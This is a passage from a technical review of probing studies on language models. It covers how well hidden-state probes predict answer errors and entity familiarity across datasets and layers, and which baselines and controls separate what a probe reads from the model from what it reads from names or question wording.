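| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The classifier that saw only the question text beat the probe on TriviaQA itself in five of the six models. The probe was clearly better on birth years, cities and sums, so it had learned something about the models that carries over to new questions. The probe failed on GSM8K, which requires several steps of reasoning.

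Familiarity may explain much of the transfer. Every birth-year question has the same form, so scores differ mostly because of the person asked about. In Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring correct answers were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, while one of the lowest-scoring was about the actor Jim Carter. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. Cheang and colleagues would expect such a probe to miss this kind of error. Familiarity with names can't explain the result for sums, but familiarity with numbers might, since small numbers are more common in text and easier to add.

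High scores on a single dataset are weaker evidence, because a probe can often predict errors from the topic. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 science questions correctly and 20 of 100 history questions. A probe that detects only the topic would have an AUROC of 0.85, even though it can't separate any two questions within a subject. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, conclude that existing methods rely heavily on such cues. On one dataset they examined, Llama 3 8B's accuracy was close to 0 or 100 percent in many subject areas. They propose estimating how well the question alone predicts errors and subtracting this from the probe's performance:

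contribution of the model's own state ≈ full performance − performance from the question alone

The subtraction can be too strict. An entity's fame predicts what a model knows about it and is also partly visible in the question, so the formula would assign the shared part to the question even if the probe read it from the model's memory.

Two studies from November 2026 found poorer transfer than Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did. In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on nine sets of medical questions and five sets of questions about a supplied passage. Testing a probe on another set of the same type lowered the average AUROC from 0.62 to 0.56 for medical questions and from 0.76 to 0.71 for passage questions. Probes trained on one type and tested on the other performed at chance (0.50 and 0.49). This last result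 is unsurprising, because answering questions about a supplied passage depends more on reading comprehension than on recall.

Training on eight medical sets at once raised the AUROC on the ninth to 0.63. Keeping only 250 of the 2,560 dimensions, chosen for how consistently they separated right from wrong answers across the sets, raised it to 0.69. But 250 dimensions picked at random gave 0.68. The improvement therefore came mostly from reducing overfitting to the training questions, and very little from selecting dimensions that track errors.

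How well a probe transfers between datasets also depends on the model. Kazei tested correctness probes across three datasets, including PopQA, and compared their accuracy with that of always predicting the more common outcome. Llama's probe beat this baseline by 18.9 points on the dataset it was trained on and by 15.2 points on the others. Gemma's probe had a larger margin than Qwen's on its training dataset, but on the other datasets both did worse than the baseline on average. A probe that works well on one dataset may therefore be useless on another, even for the same model.

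### Known facts and wrong answers

A probe could measure a model's knowledge of individual facts perfectly and still miss many errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests this with ScientistQA, a set of questions in which a model must choose between two people. For each question, the model also answers two simpler ones, one about a fact that rules out the wrong candidate and one about a fact that fits the right candidate.

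A version of Anthropic's Claude answered both simpler questions correctly in 76.34 percent of cases. It still chose the wrong person in 18.99 percent of those cases, and these made up 60.66 percent of all its errors. From these figures, its overall error rate was

0.7634 × 0.1899 / 0.6066 ≈ 24 percent

and its error rate in the remaining cases was about 40 percent. Knowing both facts thus halved the error rate, but most of the errors still occurred when the model knew them. Looking up those facts would not necessarily help, because the model could already state them.

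Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, suggest that these errors are partly caused by the frequency of competing associations. In one example, a model has to choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, but the model picks Clapton. Tong and colleagues suspect that "Warner Bros. Records" is more strongly linked to Clapton in the training text, although it fits both men.

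They tested the role of frequency by training existing models further on facts about 50 pairs of invented people. The people in each pair shared four facts, and the researchers varied how unevenly the training text presented one of them. The more uneven the exposure, the more the models' later choices shifted in the direction of the training. The measured preference rose from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral-3, but only from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama 3.2. Since the researchers controlled the frequencies, this is good evidence that frequency can affect an answer even when both candidates fit the description. But they varied how often a person was linked to a fact, which a count of the person's name doesn't measure.

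### Checking the answer as well as the entity

Tong and colleagues also built a detector based on this explanation. It finds the keyword in the question that most affects the model's preference between the two candidates, removes it and has the model answer again. The model often switches to the right answer if a misleading association caused its first answer to be wrong, whereas removing the keyword more often leaves it undecided if its first answer was right. On ScientistQA questions whose facts the model knew, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.91. It needs additional model runs and is easiest to apply when a question names its candidates.

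A cheaper option is to train a probe on hidden states that also cover the answer. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, append the word "True" or "False" to a question and the model's own answer. The probe has to predict whether the added word is appropriate:

z = c after "True", and z = 1 − c after "False"

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They trained the probes on TriviaQA in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Without retraining, the AUROC was 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval, another question set, and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA. Ordinary probes for correctness at the end of the answer reached 0.61 to 0.69 and 0.54 to 0.64, and did better in only one of the six comparisons.

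Bhandari and colleagues attribute the better transfer to the labels, which they say prevent a probe from using shortcuts such as answer length. Length alone does not predict z, because every kind of answer appears equally often with both labels. But a nonlinear probe can combine length with the added word. Suppose that 70 percent of short answers are right and 70 percent of long ones are wrong. A probe that accepts "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones will be correct 70 percent of the time. An entity's familiarity could serve as a shortcut in the same way. The two kinds of probe also read different token positions, so the better transfer may not come from the labels at all.

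Bhandari and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each question, so many of their questions have both a right and a wrong answer from the same model. Testing only on such pairs would remove the problem of familiarity. The entity, its frequency and everything the model has stored about it are the same for both answers, so a probe could rank the right answer higher only by using information about the answers themselves.

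## Early and late layers compared

The classifiers and probes described so far use vectors from different depths. EI-ARAG stops at layer 1, KEEN uses layers about three quarters of the way up, and several familiarity signals peak in between. One reason is that a model needs several layers to turn the tokens of a name into a representation of the entity.

### How a model assembles a name

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) illustrates the process with an idealised example, a sentence about Michael Jordan that should continue with "basketball". An attention head copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". An MLP at that position responds to the combination and adds information about basketball. Another attention head then copies that information to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word.

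This outline largely follows the 2023 experiments of Geva and colleagues on GPT-2 and GPT-J. At each layer, they converted the hidden state at the last token of a name into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then counted how many of the top 50 appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in an upper layer of GPT-2 include "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share of related tokens rose through the layers to almost 50 percent. At layer 0, it was 4 percent for the average of the name's token vectors and 19 percent for the best single token. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs lowered the share in a later layer by about 88 percent, compared with less than 30 percent for attention layers.

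The hidden state at the name then contains many attributes, but the one needed to answer the question doesn't stand out. On average, the right answer ranked about 1,000th in the vocabulary. In 68 percent of prompts, at least one attention layer then added to the final position a vector whose top token was the model's answer. MLPs did so in 31 percent.

Much of the processing happens in layer 1. When Geva and colleagues gave later attention layers the layer 0 vectors for the words outside the name, attention extracted the answer in only 5 percent of prompts, compared with 59 percent for layer 1 vectors. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* also found that no single attention or MLP block had much effect on the finished representation of a name, except in the first layer.

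In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models. They added noise to a name's input embeddings, restored the clean output of one attention or MLP layer at the name's last token, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. Early MLPs had the largest effects in most GPT and LLaMA models. In Qwen models, early attention layers also had large effects, and blocking those layers made the model's top tokens less related to the entity.

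Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention layers. But attention also has to bring the first part of a name to its last token. A layer that only brings "Michael" to "Jordan" would produce both results without storing any facts, because later MLPs can't retrieve anything about Michael Jordan without the first name.

Another of their experiments fits this explanation better. They restored the hidden state at the name but kept selected layers at their noisy output. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, keeping attention noisy reduced the recovery by 8 percent, while keeping MLPs noisy reduced it by 84 percent. Choe and colleagues suggest instead that information can bypass a blocked attention layer.

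*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar division of labour in models that fill in masked words instead of generating text from left to right. Restoring the first block's attention together with the MLPs of the next eight blocks gave a recovery score of 0.943, compared with 0.238 for the attention alone and 0.781 for the MLPs alone. The paper suggests that the MLPs depend on the first attention layer's output at the name. However, the two separate scores add up to 1.02, so the contributions could also be mostly independent.

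### Telling entities apart

A model that has assembled a name from its tokens should be able to distinguish the entity from others. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, using 164,516 sentences about 7,877 entities and five models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B. The hidden state at a name can't reflect later words, so the researchers gave the model each sentence twice and took the hidden state at the name's final token in the second copy, after the model had processed the whole sentence once.

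Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) reduced these vectors to 20 dimensions by finding directions along which labelled groups differ most relative to the spread within each group. Linear probes trained on the 20 numbers identified the entity with an F1 score of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect. The best layers were about a fifth of the way up the model (layers 6 to 8 of 32 in LLaMA 2 7B).

A second measure needs no trained probe. It averages the vectors of each entity and assigns every vector to the cluster with the nearest average. Then

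purity = share of vectors that belong to the most common entity in their cluster

inverse purity = share of vectors in their own entity's cluster

F1 = 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity)

LLaMA 2 7B scored 0.80 with 10 dimensions, 0.91 with 20 and 0.93 with all 4,096. The information that separates the entities therefore fits into a small part of the space. Reducing the dimensions was also necessary for a fair test, because random vectors scored 0.99 in 4,096 dimensions and only 0.01 in 20. Each vector contributes to its own entity's average, and with thousands of dimensions that is enough to make it closest to that average, even when the vectors are random.

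The overall scores are less impressive than they look. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, reached 0.85 in 20 dimensions, the same as GPT-2, so most names in the collection evidently identify their entity without context. LDA also uses the entity labels, and the paper describes separate training and test data for the probes but not for this step, so the scores may be somewhat inflated. The random vectors don't test for this, because the researchers generated them directly in 20 dimensions without using LDA. Applying LDA to random vectors with 4,096 dimensions would be a better control.

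Difficult names are more informative. Some are ambiguous, such as "Georgia", which can mean the country or the US state. Others are very different names for the same entity, such as "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" for one rugby team. The table shows the scores for LLaMA 2 7B, each summarising F1 across degrees of difficulty.

| Layer | Ambiguous names | Entities with varying names |
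|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 24 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 32 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

For ambiguous names, layer 0 scores no better than a fixed random vector for each name (0.375), as expected, because it contains nothing from the rest of the sentence. The score more than doubles at layer 1 and then hardly changes. The score for identifying different names that belong together takes several more layers to rise, then declines in the upper half of the model. At the last layer it is barely above FastText's 0.61.

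The two columns come from the same model and token position, so the shape of a layer curve depends heavily on what the researcher measures. Sakata and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word interferes with entity information in the late layers. Repeating the sentence may add to this interference, because the model can copy the next word from the first occurrence, and that word depends more on the sentence than on the entity.

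Sakata and colleagues also tested whether a model can use these vectors. They inserted the vector of a name into a prompt and asked the model which of two similar entities, such as San Diego and San Francisco, the name referred to. With vectors from layer 4, the best layer, LLaMA 2 13B chose correctly about 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Vectors from late layers gave lower accuracy, but this doesn't show that they contain less information about the entity. They inserted each vector into the layer it came from, so the model had few layers left in which to use the late ones.

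### How much a model knows, by depth

Gottesman and Geva compared several choices of layers for KEEN, which predicts the share of questions about an entity that a model answers correctly. The table gives the correlations between KEEN's scores and the model's accuracy.

| Layers | Pythia 12B | LLaMA 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| First three | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| One upper-intermediate layer | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Three upper-intermediate layers (standard KEEN) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
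| Five upper-intermediate layers | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Last three | 0.64 | 0.63 |

With 694 test entities, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.03 or less. The first three layers are therefore clearly worse, while the upper-intermediate and last layers are indistinguishable. The comparison doesn't include the lower-middle layers, so the scores could peak well before the layers that KEEN uses.

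These figures are for the variant of KEEN that first converts hidden states into vocabulary scores with the output matrix W. Geva and colleagues caution that this conversion is only approximate, especially in early layers. That makes the top tokens harder to interpret, but it need not put a probe at a disadvantage. If θ contains the probe's weights, then

θ · (W h) = (Wᵀθ) · h

so a linear probe on the token scores is also a linear probe on the hidden state. If the columns of W are linearly independent, it can express any linear function of h. KEEN's normalisation steps complicate this slightly, and training might find good weights more easily in late layers, which are closer to the form that W expects. Repeating the comparison with unconverted hidden states would show whether this matters.

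### The results side by side

The table below includes the layer results from earlier sections.

| Study | Target | Token position | Probe or measure | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Whether retrieval helps | Average over the question | Three-layer network | Flat from layer 1 |
| Li and colleagues | Word frequency | The token itself | Distance from the average vector | Lowest layers |
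| Sakata and colleagues | Which entity a name means | Last name token, sentence repeated | Linear probe on 20 dimensions | About a fifth of the way up |
| *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* | The full name | Last name token | The model itself, with a learned prompt | Middle |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Known or unknown entity | Last name token | Single autoencoder latents | Around layer 9 of 26, then level |
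| Srinivas and colleagues | Real or invented name | Last name token | Logistic regression | Just before the middle |
| Gottesman and Geva | Share of questions answered correctly | Last name token | Linear probe with a sigmoid | Upper-intermediate to last, lower middle untested |

Most of the apparent disagreements come from comparing probes for different targets. Word frequency is a property of the token alone, while the number of questions a model can answer about an entity depends on facts that MLPs add over many layers. A probe for the number of answerable questions should therefore do better in later layers.

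The familiarity studies and KEEN have more similar targets and use the same position. Their results are also compatible, because the separation scores of Ferrando and colleagues levelled off after layer 9. A curve that rises through the early layers and then stays high would fit both sets of results.

The studies of entity identity and full names differ more in their tasks than in their positions. Sakata and colleagues' probe only has to choose among entities it saw in training, while recovering a full name requires generating every token in the right order. In the full-name study, "Yangon" also counted as a wrong answer for "Rangoon", although both names refer to the same city. The later peak in that study is therefore weak evidence that models identify entities later than Sakata and colleagues found.

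The conflict between EI-ARAG and KEEN is harder to explain, because both studies used LLaMA 2 7B and questions based on PopQA. EI-ARAG's accuracy hardly changed after layer 1, while KEEN's correlation rose from 0.45 in the first three layers to 0.64 in higher layers. KEEN uses only the last token of the entity's name, while EI-ARAG averages over the whole question, including the words that show what kind of fact it asks for. EI-ARAG's classifier is also nonlinear, so it may gain less from the later layers.

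EI-ARAG's accuracy is also an insensitive measure. The decision to retrieve matters only when retrieval changes whether the answer is right, which was the case for 13.0 + 8.1 = 21.1 percent of questions in the main results. Suppose that a deeper layer let the classifier decide correctly on an extra 5 percent of those questions. Accuracy would then rise by

0.05 × 21.1 ≈ 1.1 points

This is only slightly more than the standard error of 0.8 points in the main results, so the curve could look flat even if there were a modest improvement. Training both classifiers on both kinds of vector with the same labels would show how much of the conflict is real.

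Averaging can change which information is easy to extract. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* compared the vector of a name's last token with the average of the vectors for all the name's tokens in Microsoft's Phi-2. The average was better for recovering the full name but worse for predicting related entities, such as the country of a landmark. With 50 training examples, a linear map from the last token's vector gave the right country for 74 percent of test landmarks. A study that averages vectors may therefore get a different curve across layers from one that doesn't, even for the same property.

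Even matching the target and position isn't always enough, as the mismatch between Li and colleagues' surprisal scores and their RoBERTa plots shows.

The best relative depth for a probe may also differ between model families, for instance if early attention layers contribute more in Qwen models than in GPT models.

### Why a flat curve is unsurprising

Each transformer block adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it. If a linear probe with weights w can read a property at layer 1, its score at a later layer l is

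w · h(l) = w · h(1) + Σ w · (a(k) + m(k)), with k running from 2 to l

The score from layer 1 remains in the sum, and later blocks can only add to it or subtract from it. Suppose the probe at layer 1 gives a frequent film a score of 3 and a rare film a score of 1. If the later blocks add 0.5 to both, the scores become 3.5 and 1.5, and the gap is still 2. The probe gets worse only if later blocks narrow the gap between frequent and rare films or spread out the scores within each group.

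Researchers usually train a new probe for each layer, which makes a flat curve even more likely. If later blocks have disturbed the direction an earlier probe used, the new probe can use one of the many other directions in a vector with thousands of dimensions. A property can therefore remain readable up to the last layer even if no block after the first does anything with it. EI-ARAG's flat curve is not evidence that LLaMA 2 keeps computing entity frequency or uses it to answer.

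If the curve falls, later blocks must have obscured the property or moved it into a form that the probe can't use. This seems to happen in the upper half of LLaMA 2 for entities with varying names.

### Information and ease of reading

It is tempting to interpret a rising curve as a sign that the model gradually adds information about an entity's frequency. But as Alain and Bengio pointed out, information in the strict sense can't grow with depth. If a text makes clear which entity it is about, it also fixes the entity's frequency F, since the number of mentions in the training text no longer changes. Let h(l) now stand for the hidden states at all positions in layer l, and let I be mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Then

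I(F; h(l)) ≤ I(F; h(0))

because h(l) is a function of h(0), from which every token and its position are recoverable.

Layer curves therefore measure how easily a given probe can extract a property, not whether the property is present. This also applies to KEEN's target, because when a frozen model always picks its most probable next token, the text of a question determines whether the answer will be right.

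Later layers can make frequency easier to extract, even though they add no information in the strict sense. If they give the embeddings of well-known films a shared feature, a probe trained on some films can also work on others. An increase in probe performance on new names from early to late layers is therefore evidence about how the model transforms names.

The argument holds only if the text identifies the entity. "Georgia" alone could mean the country or the US state, and no layer can determine which if the context doesn't make it clear.

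It also applies only to the hidden states at all positions together. A single position can gain information from other tokens through attention. Suppose that a dataset mentions Michael Jordan and an obscure Tobias Jordan equally often, and a probe has to predict which of the two is frequent in the training text. At layer 0, "Jordan" has the same vector in both names, so it provides 0 bits of information and no probe on it can exceed an AUROC of 0.5. From layer 1 on, the position can also contain information about the first name, which is enough to provide the full 1 bit that the two tokens together already contained at layer 0.

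The attempts to recover full names show this effect in a real model. The researchers inserted a name's vector and a learned prompt vector into Phi-2's input and had the model generate the name. With only the last token's vector, the model reproduced 33 percent of names exactly at layer 0 and up to 64 percent in the middle layers. With the average of all the name's token vectors, it reproduced 51 percent at layer 0, so the other tokens' vectors contained much of the information missing from the last one. But the average doesn't record the order of the tokens, and the model turned "ITALY" into "YALIT".

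When the researchers replaced names with random sequences of three tokens, Phi-2 recovered at most 9 percent of the sequences from the last token's vector, so attention does not simply copy every earlier token forward.

KEEN's improvement from the early to the upper-intermediate layers could come both from information arriving from other tokens and from that information taking a form that is easier for a linear probe to read. To separate these causes, a researcher could train the same kind of probe on the vectors of all the name's tokens, concatenated in order. These vectors contain the complete name at layer 0, so any improvement in later layers could come only from the name's information becoming easier for the probe to read.

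## Checks on whether a probe reads the model or only the name

A probe can score well without using anything the language model learned. It may rely on the wording of a name, for example, or on labels it has memorised. Researchers have checks for most of these problems, but no single check covers them all.

### Memorised labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much memorisation can inflate a probe's score. They used ELMo, an older language model without transformer blocks, and trained probes to assign one of 45 parts of speech to each word. For comparison, they built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cat" might count as a verb wherever it appears. ELMo can't have learned these labels from text, so a probe has to recognise each word and remember its label. The difference between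 the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For a linear probe and a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, the results were

- linear probe: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0
- network: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The two probes are almost equally accurate, but the network learns random labels nearly as well as real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

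Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise them. Such memorisation could also inflate probe scores at layer 1 of a transformer.

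Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to design them for whole sentences. Designing them for entities is similarly difficult, because if every film gets a random label and the test contains only new films, any probe will score at chance, however much it can memorise. Random labels would be more informative if they were attached to parts of names that recur, such as one label for everyone called Jordan. A probe that learns such labels could also have memorised that the Jordans in its training data are mostly famous.

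*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also criticises control tasks, because they don't resemble real language. In a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, so memorisation is the best strategy. The paper proposes comparing a representation with an altered version of itself, but Belinkov reports that later work found the two criteria almost equivalent. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48 percent on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the paper, but another test indicated the opposite. Hidden states that identify each word clearly make random labels easier to learn, so a high control score doesn't always indicate a flaw in the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how briefly the labels can be encoded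 using the hidden states. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well produces a longer code.

A probe for entity frequency can be highly selective even if it reads only the name. If famous films tend to have English titles, for example, a probe that detects a title's language would do well on fame and badly on random labels. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property, but that conclusion is too strong for entity frequency.

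### Models with random weights

A model with random weights has learned nothing about any entity. If a probe works as well on its hidden states as on those of the trained model, the score comes from the input. Such baselines can score high. When Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's word vectors but replaced the layers above them with untrained ones, a linear probe still labeled 96.3 percent of words with the correct part of speech.

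Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, autoencoders trained on Pythia models with random weights got reconstruction and interpretability scores similar to those for the trained models. A latent with a plausible description is therefore weak evidence by itself of what the model has learned. The latents for known and unknown entities that Ferrando and colleagues found have better support, because steering along them changed how often Gemma refused. Repeating the search in a randomly initialised Gemma would still show how much of the separation between known and unknown entities comes from the form of their names.

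An untrained model is an imperfect baseline for entity frequency. The tokenizer usually splits rare names into more pieces, so even without training, a probe may get some frequency information from the number of pieces.

Another version of the baseline keeps the trained input embeddings and randomises only the transformer blocks. This would help explain the result in EI-ARAG, where accuracy rose by 2.4 points between layer 0 and layer 1. If a random first block produced the same rise, the gain would come from mixing the tokens, not from anything LLaMA 2 learned about combining them.

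### What the spelling gives away

The Polish study *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* includes classifiers that use only an entity's name. The best one used character n-grams (short sequences of letters such as "wsk") and separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.859 to 0.934 for the probes on hidden states in the largest model of each family. Length and number of tokens gave 0.61 or below, because Brzezinka had chosen invented names that split into about as many tokens as the real ones.

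The probes clearly beat the spelling, but the spelling gets most of the way there. Measured from guessing, it covers

- (0.786 − 0.5) / (0.934 − 0.5) ≈ 66 percent of the best probe's advantage
- (0.786 − 0.5) / (0.859 − 0.5) ≈ 80 percent of the weakest probe's advantage

The n-gram baseline may also be too weak. A classifier trained on a modest list of names can learn only a few regularities, while a language model has processed a vast number of names. The model could detect that an invented name is slightly odd without having any record of which real people exist. Brzezinka accepts that spelling can't be fully excluded and suggests testing real entities that appeared after a model's training data ended. Their names are as natural as any others, so a probe that rates them as unfamiliar must be using something other than spelling. The 283 recent songs that Ferrando and colleagues tested provide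 such a check, although song titles are often reused.

Researchers can also choose test cases with misleading wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which capabilities a query requires, then tested them on 220 deceptively worded queries. The probes for Llama 3.1 8B were right 79 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for classifiers based on word counts, n-grams and sentence embeddings. An equivalent test for entity frequency would pair famous films that have strange titles, such as *Koyaanisqatsi*, with obscure films that have ordinary ones.

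### Predicting one model's knowledge from another's embeddings

Character n-grams contain no knowledge of the world, so a probe can beat them without using anything specific to the model under study. A harder baseline is a different model. Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, developed a method called PEEK that predicts what a language model knows without looking inside it:

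1. They take true facts from DBpedia and YAGO, two databases derived largely from Wikipedia, and turn each into a sentence such as "Kerala is the birth place of Sathaar."
2. They ask the language model either whether the sentence is true or whether it is false, choosing at random. The fact counts as known if the model gives the right answer.
3. A separate embedding model turns the sentence into a vector.
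4. A single linear layer learns to predict from this vector whether the fact is known, and they test it on other facts.

The table gives AUROCs for five of the seven embedding models and, for comparison, a classifier trained on Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states. The classifier was trained at layers 10, 20 and 30, and the best result is reported. Of the five embedding models, ULTRA works on a graph of facts and the other four work on text.

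| Source of the vectors | Llama 3.1 8B, DBpedia | Llama 3.1 8B, YAGO | GPT-4o, DBpedia | GPT-4o, YAGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B hidden states | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| NV-Embed | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Linq | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| GTE | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| MPNet | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| ULTRA | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

On DBpedia, NV-Embed predicted Llama's answers 20 points better than Llama's own hidden states did. On YAGO, Linq led by 10 points. Most of the other differences are too small to interpret, since repeated runs varied by up to 5 points, and choosing the best of seven embedding models inflates the method's results. Still, a model's own hidden states were not always better than another model's embeddings at predicting what it would get right.

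The paper's headline figure, an accuracy of up to 90 percent, is less convincing. For GPT-4o-mini on DBpedia, three embedding models have the same accuracy, 90.42 percent. This would happen if all three predicted a single label for every fact, although the paper lists only 66.67 percent for always predicting the more common label.

PEEK did no better than chance on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.52. That model answered only 51 to 52 percent of questions correctly, and Sharma and colleagues compare predicting its answers to predicting a random number generator. A model that always said "yes" would be about as accurate, because it would be right whenever the question happened to contain "true". But always saying "yes" can't be the full explanation if the classifiers saw only the factual sentence, since classifiers using the smaller Llama's hidden states still reached 0.67 on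 DBpedia.

A model's yes-or-no answers can misrepresent what it has computed. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model said yes to all of them, though only half were valid. A linear probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96 on types of argument that were not in its training data.

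### What an outside model can show

PEEK's results have two possible explanations. The sentence may indicate how difficult a fact is, for instance because models are more often right about countries than about former hockey teams. Or the embedding model may itself encode how well known an entity is. NV-Embed and Linq are both built from Mistral 7B, whose training text probably overlaps a great deal with Llama's. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the embedding models may also have been trained on text written by GPT models.

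NV-Embed's success undermines the claim that a probe detects a model's awareness of its own knowledge. To support that claim, the probe has to predict better from the model's own hidden states than from another model's, with similar amounts of training and tuning for both. The weaker claim that LLaMA's hidden states encode the frequency of *Rashomon* could still be true, because two models can both encode it.

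Seo and colleagues chose a much smaller outside model, sBERT, because its 22.7 million parameters can't store many facts. sBERT predicted whether Llama 3 8B would answer questions from the ParaRel dataset correctly with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.89 for Llama's own hidden states. Predictions from sBERT mostly reflect the wording of the question, while predictions from NV-Embed also reflect what a similar model has learned from similar text.

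The best outside model for such a test may be a closely related one, such as PLLuM's base model. If PLLuM's hidden states predicted its correct answers much better than the base model's did, spelling and general fame would be unlikely to explain the difference.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) detects claims that a supplied document doesn't support, using the hidden states of a model that didn't write them. Leaving all of a writer model's examples out of the training data lowered AUROC by only about 0.02. An outside model's success is unsurprising here because it can compare the claim with the document, so this result has little bearing on whether hidden states record entity frequency.

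A model's own output is another baseline. In Villuri and colleagues' experiment, the difference between Qwen3-0.6B's scores for "YES" and "NO" ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89, even though the model always answered yes. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the output scores reached 0.980 and the probe 0.989, so access to the hidden states added little. When models had to write their own conclusions, visible features such as length and format did better than the probe. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten such features predicted correctness at 0.95, compared with 0.82 for hidden states. A retrieval system that already has the output scores may not need a probe.

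### Entity type, template and language

A random split of the questions often leaves the same entity in both training and test data. PopQA asks for the director, screenwriter and composer of films, so a probe could learn to associate a film with wrong answers from one question and apply this to another question about the same film. In PEEK's DBpedia sample, only 191 of the 347 entities in the test facts were absent from the training facts. An entity split prevents this overlap by placing all questions about an entity in either the training or the test data. It can change the results considerably, as it did for the Gemma-4 probes in the Polish study.

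Splitting by entity doesn't remove differences between types. A probe trained on some films and some cities can learn that cities are usually frequent and apply this to new cities. A stricter test leaves out a whole relation or type, for example by training on directors and testing on composers. Seo and colleagues did something similar with ParaRel by separating its subject areas. AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58 for sBERT and from 0.89 to 0.70 for Llama's hidden states. Because the hidden states' lead over sBERT roughly doubled, their lower score is better evidence that they contain information the wording doesn't.

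A probe can also use the form of a question as a shortcut. In HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, some questions offer only two possible answers, so guessing often works. Excluding these questions reduced AUROC from 0.68 to 0.55 for sBERT and from 0.81 to 0.73 for the hidden states.

Researchers can also keep all the types and shuffle the labels within each. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Hidden states from early steps do so more often, so a probe could score above chance by learning only the position of a step. To check for this, the paper also trains probes on labels shuffled among hidden states from the same step. The probes trained on the real labels scored higher by an average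 of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than the position of a step.

Suppose a dataset has 100 cities, of which 80 are frequent, and 100 films, of which 20 are frequent. Shuffling the labels within each type leaves these numbers unchanged, so the control probe can learn only that cities are more often frequent. For a random frequent entity and a random rare one:

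- the frequent one is a city and the rare one a film with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the control probe ranks them correctly
- both have the same type with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and it has to guess

The control's expected AUROC is 0.64 + 0.32 / 2 = 0.80. A real probe with an AUROC of 0.85 would therefore have learned little beyond the type. Shuffling within languages or question templates works the same way.

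Page views vary continuously, so they call for a partial correlation. Let r_pc be the correlation between a probe's scores and the logarithm of the real counts, r_pv the correlation between the scores and log page views, and r_cv the one between counts and page views. The correlation between scores and counts that remains after controlling for page views is

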